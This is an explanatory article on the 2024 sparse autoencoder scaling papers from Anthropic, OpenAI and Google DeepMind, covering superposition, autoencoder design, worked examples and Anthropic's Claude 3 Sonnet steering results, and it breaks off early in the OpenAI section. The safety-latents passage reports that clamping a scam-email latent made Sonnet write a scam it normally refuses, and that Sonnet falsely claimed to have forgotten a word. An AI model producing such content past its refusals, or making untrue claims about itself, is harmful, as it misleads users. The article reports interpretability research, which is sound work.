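# The sparse autoencoder scaling results of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024

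## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what was known by early 2024

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large set that it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise. Between April and August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work that took the method from small research models to large ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published on 21 May, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind published new training methods from April onwards, and in August it released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues,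 2024), a collection of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

By the end of 2023, researchers had published a theory of how language models store concepts, a standard design for the autoencoder, and some encouraging results on small models. All three companies started from this work.

### Directions and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a single layer's addition is typically only a small fraction of the total. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains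 a row of units called neurons and works on one token at a time. The numbers at any of these points are called the model's activations.

Reading a language model's activations neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to be interpretable, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates.

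The linear representation hypothesis instead holds that a model represents a concept (called a "feature") as a direction in the space of activations, and that the distance along that direction is the concept's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model with a few thousand dimensions seems to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) developed the superposition hypothesis, which is that models store the extra features along directions that are only nearly at right angles, causing some interference between them.

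*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this interference with five features in a plane, their directions spaced 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a measurement along the first direction gives 1 + cos 72°, or 1.31, instead of 1. That error is tolerable if the two rarely occur together. The trade-off between the number of features and the interference is much better in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that overlap by no more than a small fixed amount grows exponentially with the dimension.

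Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a tiny model trained to pass five artificial features of unequal importance through two dimensions. They varied the features' sparsity, meaning how often each one was absent. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

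The authors said they did not know how far this carried over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites more recent findings that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. But if something like superposition holds, finding the directions from a large set of activations alone is a well-defined task. Mathematicians already called this task sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder does it approximately, with relatively little computation.

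### The standard autoencoder

The language model under study is the subject model. The autoencoder takes one of its activation vectors, x, and passes it through two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix E, adds an offset e (a "bias"), and applies ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The result, z, has many more entries than x. Each entry is called a latent, and the aim is for nearly all latents to be zero for any given token. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results. The columns together are called the dictionary. The vector b recentres the data.

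Anthropic's 2024 paper uses "feature" both for the units of the autoencoder and for the concepts in the model being studied. Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents", which is safer because the usual dispute is whether a latent captures a real feature.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total activation of the latents, with weight λ. L1 is the usual substitute for penalizing the number of active latents, which changes in jumps, while gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The columns of D have length one in this design because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the latents tiny and the columns long.

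For an example small enough to work by hand, let the activation vector be x = (2, 0.6, 0.8) and let the dictionary hold four directions. For simplicity, let the encoder use those same directions with an offset of −0.5 for every latent, and let b = 0.

| Latent | Direction | Match with x | After the offset | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
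| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.72 | −1.22 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 0.3, 0.4). It differs from the original by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in the three coordinates, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The vector is 2 parts direction 1 and 1 part direction 2. Latent 4's match of 0.28 is interference caused only by the overlap between directions 2 and 4, and the offset removes it. The offset also subtracts 0.5 from each of latents 1 and 2, which should be active. Training can correct this by adjusting the encoder's weights.

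Latents also lose strength in a second way, which training does not repair because the loss function rewards it. Suppose the encoder outputs the correct values, 2 and 1. The error is then zero, and the loss is just the penalty, 0.3. Lowering both latents by 0.05 raises the error to 0.005 but reduces the penalty to 0.29, so the total loss falls to 0.295. In general, for a latent whose true value is a and whose direction does not overlap with the others in use, the loss is smallest at a − λ/2. The L1 penalty therefore pulls every active latent below its true value, a bias called shrinkage, which gets worse as λ increases.

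Statisticians had known since the 1990s that L1 penalties shrink estimates toward zero. Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage in autoencoders by freezing the dictionary and the choice of active latents and refitting only the strengths. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, the refitted strengths were higher on average than the originals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both replaced the penalty in 2024, partly because of this shrinkage.

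### How to tell whether one is working

A few measures recur throughout the 2024 papers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and L1 serves as a proxy for it. In the example above, L0 is 2. Reconstruction error is the squared difference between x and x̂. Researchers often divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation, which makes it comparable across models. If the average in the example were the zero vector, that guess would have an error of 5.0, and the normalised error would be 0.5 / 5.0, or 10%. Lowering either L0 or reconstruction error tends to raise the other, so it is hard to interpret one without knowing both.

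Reconstruction error weights every part of the activation equally, though a small part may strongly affect what the model does next. To measure downstream loss, which accounts for this, researchers replace the subject model's activations at one point with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the run continue, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token.

Some papers express the result as a percentage of loss recovered, where 0% means the loss is as high as it would be with the activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues warn that this measure makes autoencoders on the residual stream look better than they are, because zeroing the whole stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Percentages for an MLP layer and for a residual stream are therefore not comparable.

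Some latents are dead, meaning they never activate over a long sample of text. A latent stuck at zero receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Dead latents waste computation, and they leave the dictionary with fewer working latents than its stated size. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both counted a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens.

These numbers don't measure whether a latent means anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could assign a separate latent to practically every possible activation. It would then achieve perfect reconstruction with one latent active at a time, but reveal no structure. Evidence of meaning usually comes from people or language models examining the text that activates a latent, or from experiments in which researchers change the latent and observe the model's output.

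### From sparse coding to language models

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. In 1993, Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced sparse coding with an oversized dictionary in signal processing. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed learning the dictionary from unlabeled data. The idea became influential in image processing, and neuroscientists used it to study the visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders followed in the 2000s.

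Olshausen was also among the first to apply dictionary learning to transformers. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) learned a single dictionary for all the layers of a 12-layer BERT, an early language model from Google. They used a classical algorithm that solves for each vector's coefficients step by step, whereas an autoencoder computes them in a single pass.

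One of their directions corresponded to "left" as a form of the verb "leave". At the bottom of the network it responded to every use of the word, including left hands and left wings. By layer 4 its strongest activations were all on the verb. A classifier that used only this direction's activation told the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5, about the same as the 96.3 achieved by a version of BERT trained on labelled data for the task. This was a striking result for a method that used no labels, though it concerns only one word.

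*Toy Models of Superposition* then gave a theoretical reason why the approach should work, and named dictionary learning as one way to undo superposition. Three months later, in December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

They generated artificial activations from directions they had chosen, trained a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty on them, and checked whether its dictionary matched those directions. To their surprise it did, provided the penalty's weight, λ, fell within a range that spanned almost a factor of ten. Dictionaries up to about eight times larger than necessary still recovered nearly all the true directions.

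The results on a real six-layer language model were inconclusive. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, and the researchers could not tell whether they had found any true features. They very tentatively estimated that a model with 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features. They warned that if this estimate was right, extracting features from the largest models might take more compute than training those models had.

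Sharkey later regretted the figure, which people had read too much into, and suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. Sharkey also guessed that the report had advanced the wider research programme by 0.1 to 4 months. The report's lasting contribution was the finding that no elaborate algorithm was needed, at least on artificial data.

### The two results of autumn 2023

In September 2023 a group that Sharkey supervised, mostly from small non-profit organisations, reported clearer results on real models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). The encoder and decoder shared one set of weights. Each run used between 5 million and 50 million activation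 vectors and took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

To score the latents, they used a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages that activated a latent and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The latents scored higher than random directions, the model's own coordinates, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage was large in the early layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

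The scores were modest. The first five latents in one layer scored from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. It is hard to know how much of the shortfall is due to the latents and how much to GPT-4's descriptions.

A second experiment, which did not depend on descriptions, used a task in which a model sees two names and a sentence like "Alice gave a snack to", and should supply the other person's name. The group ran Pythia-410M on one such sentence, overwrote some of its latents with values from a run in which the other name was different, and measured how far the predictions moved towards the new name. They needed to overwrite fewer latents than principal components to get the same shift, so the dictionary picked out parts of the activation that the model used for this task.

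The reconstructions were poor, however. When the group replaced Pythia-70M's layer 2 activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens its prediction is spread across) rose from 25 to 40. On MLP layers, training often failed outright, leaving so many dead latents that there were fewer live ones than neurons.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October, credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was treating them as one option among several. Another option was to train models without superposition, which the Conjecture report had also kept as a fallback.

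Bricken and colleagues gave up on training models whose neurons each have a single meaning, because of a counterexample. It has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for just one kind, the model predicts that kind's token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron that fires for two kinds therefore gives better predictions, even without superposition. The remaining approach was to analyze models after training.

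They chose a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the smallest model in which the problem arises. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors, far more data than Cunningham's group had used. They periodically reset dead latents during training, pointing them at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. In the run they studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 latents still never fired over 100 million tokens, and they set aside another 292 that hardly ever fired.

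The clearest case was a latent for Arabic script that no neuron came close to matching. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

For a broader check, one author scored a random sample of latents and neurons out of 14, without knowing which was which. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each unit to judge which tokens that unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. I think the blind scoring is the stronger evidence, but it is limited to one rater and 162 units.

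The autoencoder's coverage of the MLP layer was incomplete. When its reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised against relying on these percentages because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last.

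Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the latents reflected the model or only the text it processed. When they randomly shuffled the model's weights, the autoencoder found mostly latents for single tokens, and others that nobody could interpret. A second model that differed only in its random initialization gave much the same dictionary. The median latent had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to hold, although more than half of the latents belonged to a cluster that almost never fired and that Nanda could not interpret.

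Bricken and colleagues found that a latent in a small dictionary could split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. They called this feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, for letters, for digits and for strings that encode ordinary text, and one of 16,384 had many more. This left open whether a model has any definite number of features for a dictionary to find.

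Nobody had yet shown that sparse autoencoders would work on a model people used. For one MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, Bricken and colleagues considered a dictionary of a million latents, 100 for each neuron. The encoder and decoder would need 10 billion parameters each. Learning rare features might also require a substantial fraction of the subject model's own training text, and the autoencoder could end up costing more than the original model, as Conjecture had feared. Large models might also differ from small ones in some way that made the method fail, however much was spent on it. Anthropic's team was hopeful and thought that much of the remaining work was engineering and scaling, which the largest AI companies had the most practice in.

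## Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

Anthropic tested the method at scale on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model, which it had released on 4 March 2024. Templeton and colleagues studied the exact version that customers were already using, which had been fine-tuned into an assistant. They first published the paper on Anthropic's website and posted it on arXiv only in May 2026.

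### The set-up

All the activations came from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so the autoencoder takes less compute to train and run. The team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The team also hoped to avoid some of what it calls cross-layer superposition, where a model computes a single concept in pieces spread over several layers. The residual stream holds the sum of the pieces computed so far.

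Templeton and colleagues first multiplied all the activations by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. A given penalty weight λ then means roughly the same thing for models of different widths. The encoder and decoder were the standard ones, but the loss was slightly different:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₙ‖dₙ‖)

Here dᵢ is latent i's column in the decoder matrix and ‖dᵢ‖ is its length. The new loss lets the columns take any length and penalizes the product of each latent's activation and its column's length, whereas the 2023 design fixed every column at length one. Halving a latent's activation and doubling its column changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so it does not lower the loss. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from April, described this as the team's most important change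 since *Towards Monosemanticity* and also gave other labs the recipe.

The team trained three dictionaries with λ set to 5. In the table, the number of live latents is the total minus the dead ones.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the normalised error was at most 35%. For comparison, the April notes give a normalised error of 16% with 33 active latents for the residual stream of a four-layer model, also with λ at 5. The Sonnet reconstructions seem considerably rougher, though the figures for them are only bounds. Templeton and colleagues gave no figure for downstream loss,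 so it is hard to say how well Sonnet would have worked if the reconstructions had replaced its activations.

Scale seems to have caused the dead latents. In April the team had dropped its procedure for reviving dead latents because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The largest Sonnet dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones, which means the largest run wasted much of its compute. The team expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents.

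### Scaling laws

Before the largest training run, the team had to decide how to divide its compute between the number of latents and the number of training steps. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so with a fixed amount of compute, more latents mean fewer steps. Fewer steps also mean less data, since training uses each activation only once.

The team trained autoencoders over a grid of sizes and run lengths and found the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget. This loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of the budget reduced it by about the same percentage. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, the latents somewhat faster, so a hundredfold increase in the budget meant more than ten times the latents and less than ten times the steps. The best learning rate, which controls how far each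 step moves the weights, fell as the budget grew, and the team also extrapolated this trend. It used the fitted laws to set the number of steps for the 34M dictionary.

The scaling laws made the training loss of a very expensive run more predictable. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that this loss was the best thing to minimise. The April notes warned that the link between loss and usefulness might not hold at sufficient scale.

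### Whether the latents had meanings

The team began with four latents that seemed easy to interpret, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each, it took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the latent and asked Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, to score how well the text fitted the latent's description. A score of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the text. A 1 meant it was only vaguely related, or related to a part far from the activating words. A 2 meant it was loosely related to the activating words or related to words near them, and a 3 meant it cleanly identified them.

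When a latent was strongly active, the text nearly always matched the latent's proposed meaning. Weaker activations were less specific. The bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. The bridge latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary when the team tested the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages.

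The rubric tests what Anthropic calls specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. A latent could therefore score perfectly while staying inactive for most mentions of its concept. Anthropic had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check of it.

The four latents were also hand-picked. For a fairer sample, the team compared 100 random latents from the 1M dictionary with 100 random MLP neurons. It scored each by how well a written description predicted its activations, as Cunningham's group had. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. The latents were significantly more interpretable than the neurons on average, and they also scored higher on the 0–3 rubric.

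Earlier MLP layers write into the residual stream, so the autoencoder could have merely rediscovered individual neurons. To check this, the team compared a random subset of latents with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. This is good evidence that most latents are not copies of single neurons, but weaker evidence that neurons are poor units for interpreting the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents.

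The most careful case study concerned a latent for errors in code. It responded to a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in Python, and to the same mistake in C and in Scheme. It did not respond to "rihgt" in ordinary English, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to division by zero, array overflows and adding a string to a number, so it was not limited to typing errors in code. "Scaling Monosemanticity" concludes that the latent represents a broad range of programming errors, though probably not all of them, and suggests that other latents may cover other kinds.

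### Whether the model used them

A latent could track a concept perfectly and still play no part in what the model does. To test this, the team steered the model by fixing one latent at an artificial value, a procedure it calls clamping. It split each activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. If the latent's current contribution is zᵢ, its direction (at length one) is dᵢ and the chosen value is c, the new activation is

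x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Because the reconstruction error goes back in, a poor reconstruction does no damage itself. The team did this at every token and expressed c as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data.

Clamping the code-error latent to 3 times its maximum made Sonnet respond to a correct program with an invented error message. When the latent was clamped to −5 times its maximum, Sonnet gave the output that the faulty program would have produced without its bug. If the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function without the bug, though this result depended on details of the prompt. Another latent was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum made Sonnet report the product of 1 and 2 as 3 and explain that the function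 returned a sum.

The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent. When Anthropic set it to 10 times its maximum, Sonnet answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to the company's announcement of the paper. That week Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic reports that the model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross it. In a piece of the same title, the software developer Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. Anthropic said that it had changed only the model's internal activations, without retraining the model or telling it to play a part.

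These experiments were a real test of the interpretations, because the team had based each interpretation only on the text that activated the latent, then intervened on prompts where it was inactive. But the examples were selected, and most of the values were far beyond natural levels. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects typically required such values, and suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related latents together, while they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

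Anthropic's quantitative follow-up on the same model, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics, with mixed results. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test held up fairly well with steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. If those factors are in the same units as in May, the setting used for the Golden Gate Bridge latent was well outside the range.

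Some effects within that range were hard to predict from the text that activated the latent. Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias increased a measure of gender bias by 10% but also increased a measure of age bias by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while the latent for immigration itself changed it by about 4%. In a small preliminary comparison, rewording the prompt was about as precise as steering. I think the main qualification to the May results is that one can roughly infer what a latent is about from the text that activates it, but can't reliably predict the effect of raising it.

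Reproducing the bridge demonstration on a smaller model also proved difficult. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to steer Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B toward the Eiffel Tower. The relevant latent's highest observed activation was 4.77, and values above 20 almost always produced gibberish, so Louapre could not use anything close to 10 times the maximum, as Anthropic had. Louapre's best setting worked less well than simply instructing the model to mention the tower. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to Sonnet's size and how much to Anthropic's choice of latent.

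Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents that Sonnet used as intermediate steps in its reasoning. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active latent to zero to see how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the chain of facts needed to complete the sentence.

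How strongly a latent activated was a poor guide to these effects. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California latent the 97th. When the question was about the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The authors called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, they found only latents for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

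### Latents related to safety

Anthropic did this work to make models safer, and the team searched for latents connected with harm. It found many, including ones for security flaws in code, deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. Clamping several of them had the expected effect. When the team clamped a latent for scam emails to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do.

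In another case, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet normally replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word on request. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the team clamped it to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not forget. The team found this latent by checking which ones were active, not by searching for inner conflict.

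None of this showed that Sonnet was deceptive or dangerous, since a model trained on many stories about betrayal should have some representation of it. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the latents they had found were plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not shown any of them to be useful. They thought it more informative to ask when such latents become active.

### How much of the model the dictionaries covered

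Larger dictionaries had latents for finer distinctions and new subjects. One latent for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary became two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary, an example of the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had described. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary matched them.

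To measure coverage, the team gave Sonnet a phrase naming a concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet explain each one from the text that activated it. A person then judged whether any of the explanations identified the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents in its largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

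Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The team checked 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found a similar pattern in all four categories. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The 34M dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens.

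By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of latents were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. "Scaling Monosemanticity" also suggests that an autoencoder may need a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, in which case the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute would then rise by about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000 times, for this one layer, because it depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps.

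The rule is rough, partly because the team counted mentions by searching for single words, which mixed up "lead" the metal with "lead" the verb. The autoencoder's training text was also very similar to Sonnet's own, so it is hard to tell whether a concept is missing because it was rare in the autoencoder's training text or because it was rare in Sonnet's. A missing latent also does not mean that the information is missing, because latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

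### The comparison with linear probes

Researchers could already use labelled examples to find directions for concepts they had chosen in advance, so the team tested what an autoencoder added. It chose seven latents that had steered the model successfully and that it could find with one or two examples. From the same examples, it made a simple linear probe for each concept by subtracting the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. It then tried steering the model with that direction, adjusting the strength by hand.

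The probe directions worked about as well as the latents in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, which included secrecy, flattery and code errors, only the latents steered the model usefully. The team also could not interpret any of the probe directions it examined from the text that most activated them.

The test favoured the latents, because the team selected cases where steering with a latent had already worked and gave the probes almost no data. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, and that their own tuning was not systematic. They argued that a dictionary's main advantages are that it covers millions of directions after a single training run and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the inner-conflict latent.

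### The authors' doubts, and what they released

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged problems with the method and regarded some as fundamental. They had no ground truth for judging how good a dictionary was. They could minimise their loss very precisely, but they didn't know whether it measured what they cared about, or how much reconstruction error to accept in return for fewer active latents. They kept the L1 penalty and believed that the shrinkage it causes was significantly harming their results.

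Reading the residual stream at the midpoint also only partly solved the problem of concepts spread across layers. An autoencoder there cannot properly capture a concept if later layers supply part of it.

The most serious doubt was about compute. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute with their current methods than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Conjecture had raised the same worry about compute in 2022, and scaling up had not removed it.

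For reasons of safety and competition, Anthropic withheld Sonnet's size and the units on some of the plots, and it did not release the weights of the model or the autoencoders. It published the paper and an interactive browser showing text that activated individual latents. Outside researchers could browse these examples but could not run the autoencoders on their own text. Anthropic also offered interested developers a trial service for steering Claude with a subset of its latents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*.

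## OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, June 2024

On 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4. The work came from its Superalignment team, whose two leaders had left by then. Gao and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

Gao and colleagues wrote mostly about how to train a very large autoencoder and how to tell whether one autoencoder is better than another, whereas Templeton and colleagues had written mostly about what particular latents meant and what happened when they changed them. Gao and colleagues did many of their experiments on GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 with 768 dimensions, and others on GPT-4 and a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's design.

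The team took activations from the residual stream, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. It wanted a late layer that had many features but was not yet specialised in predicting the next token. It scaled every activation vector to length one. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others, so without scaling, the squared error would mostly measure how well the autoencoder reconstructed first tokens.

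### Keeping only the k largest latents

The standard autoencoder controls L0 indirectly. Researchers choose the penalty weight λ, train the autoencoder, and only then find out how many latents are active on an average token. OpenAI replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had introduced in 2013:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. L0 is therefore fixed at k for every token, and the loss only has to measure reconstruction error.

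This also removes the cause of shrinkage, since the loss no longer includes a penalty that falls when active latents are lowered. In the worked example from the first section, the vector (2, 0.6, 0.8) matched the four directions with strengths of 2.00, 1.00, −0.72 and 0.28. With k = 2, TopK keeps the first two at full strength, and 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) reproduces the vector exactly. TopK drops the interference of 0.28 on latent 4 because it is not among the two largest values, so the encoder doesn't need an offset to remove it.

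The same example shows the drawback of a fixed k. With k = 1, the squared error would be 1, because the second direction is missing. With k = 3, the autoencoder would include the interference, giving an error of about 0.08. Real text has both simple and complicated tokens, but TopK uses the same number of latents for each.

When the team refitted the strengths of the latents, those trained with the L1 penalty rose on average, but those of TopK latents did not. Refitting closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two designs, so shrinkage explains only some of TopK's advantage.

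Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the standard design and two recent alternatives, ProLU and Google DeepMind's Gated autoencoder. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than the standard design and ProLU, and about the same error as the Gated autoencoder. Its lead over the standard design grew with the number of latents. It also did better on downstream loss than its reconstruction error would suggest. The team was less confident in its downstream loss comparisons on GPT-4 than in those on GPT-2 small, though the results were consistent.

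A TopK autoencoder works best at the k it was trained with. Allowing slightly more latents at test time lowers the error, but allowing many more raises it substantially. Adding a second loss term, computed with 4k latents and weighted by one-eighth, fixed this but made results at k itself slightly worse. The problem mattered because nobody knew which k gives the most interpretable latents. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues advised people to train several autoencoders with different values of k.

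OpenAI's researchers listed the fixed k first among their method's limitations and said they would rather constrain the average number of active latents per token. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda did so six months later in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of B tokens, their method keeps the Bk largest activations in the whole batch, so a complicated token can use more than k latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, because otherwise a token's latents would depend on which other tokens were in the batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. BatchTopK improved reconstruction at the same average L0. Bussmann's group did not directly test whether the latents were as interpretable.

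### Preventing dead latents

OpenAI had the same problem with dead latents as Anthropic. In a test with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, up to 90% died when the team did nothing to prevent it. Two measures together solved most of the problem.

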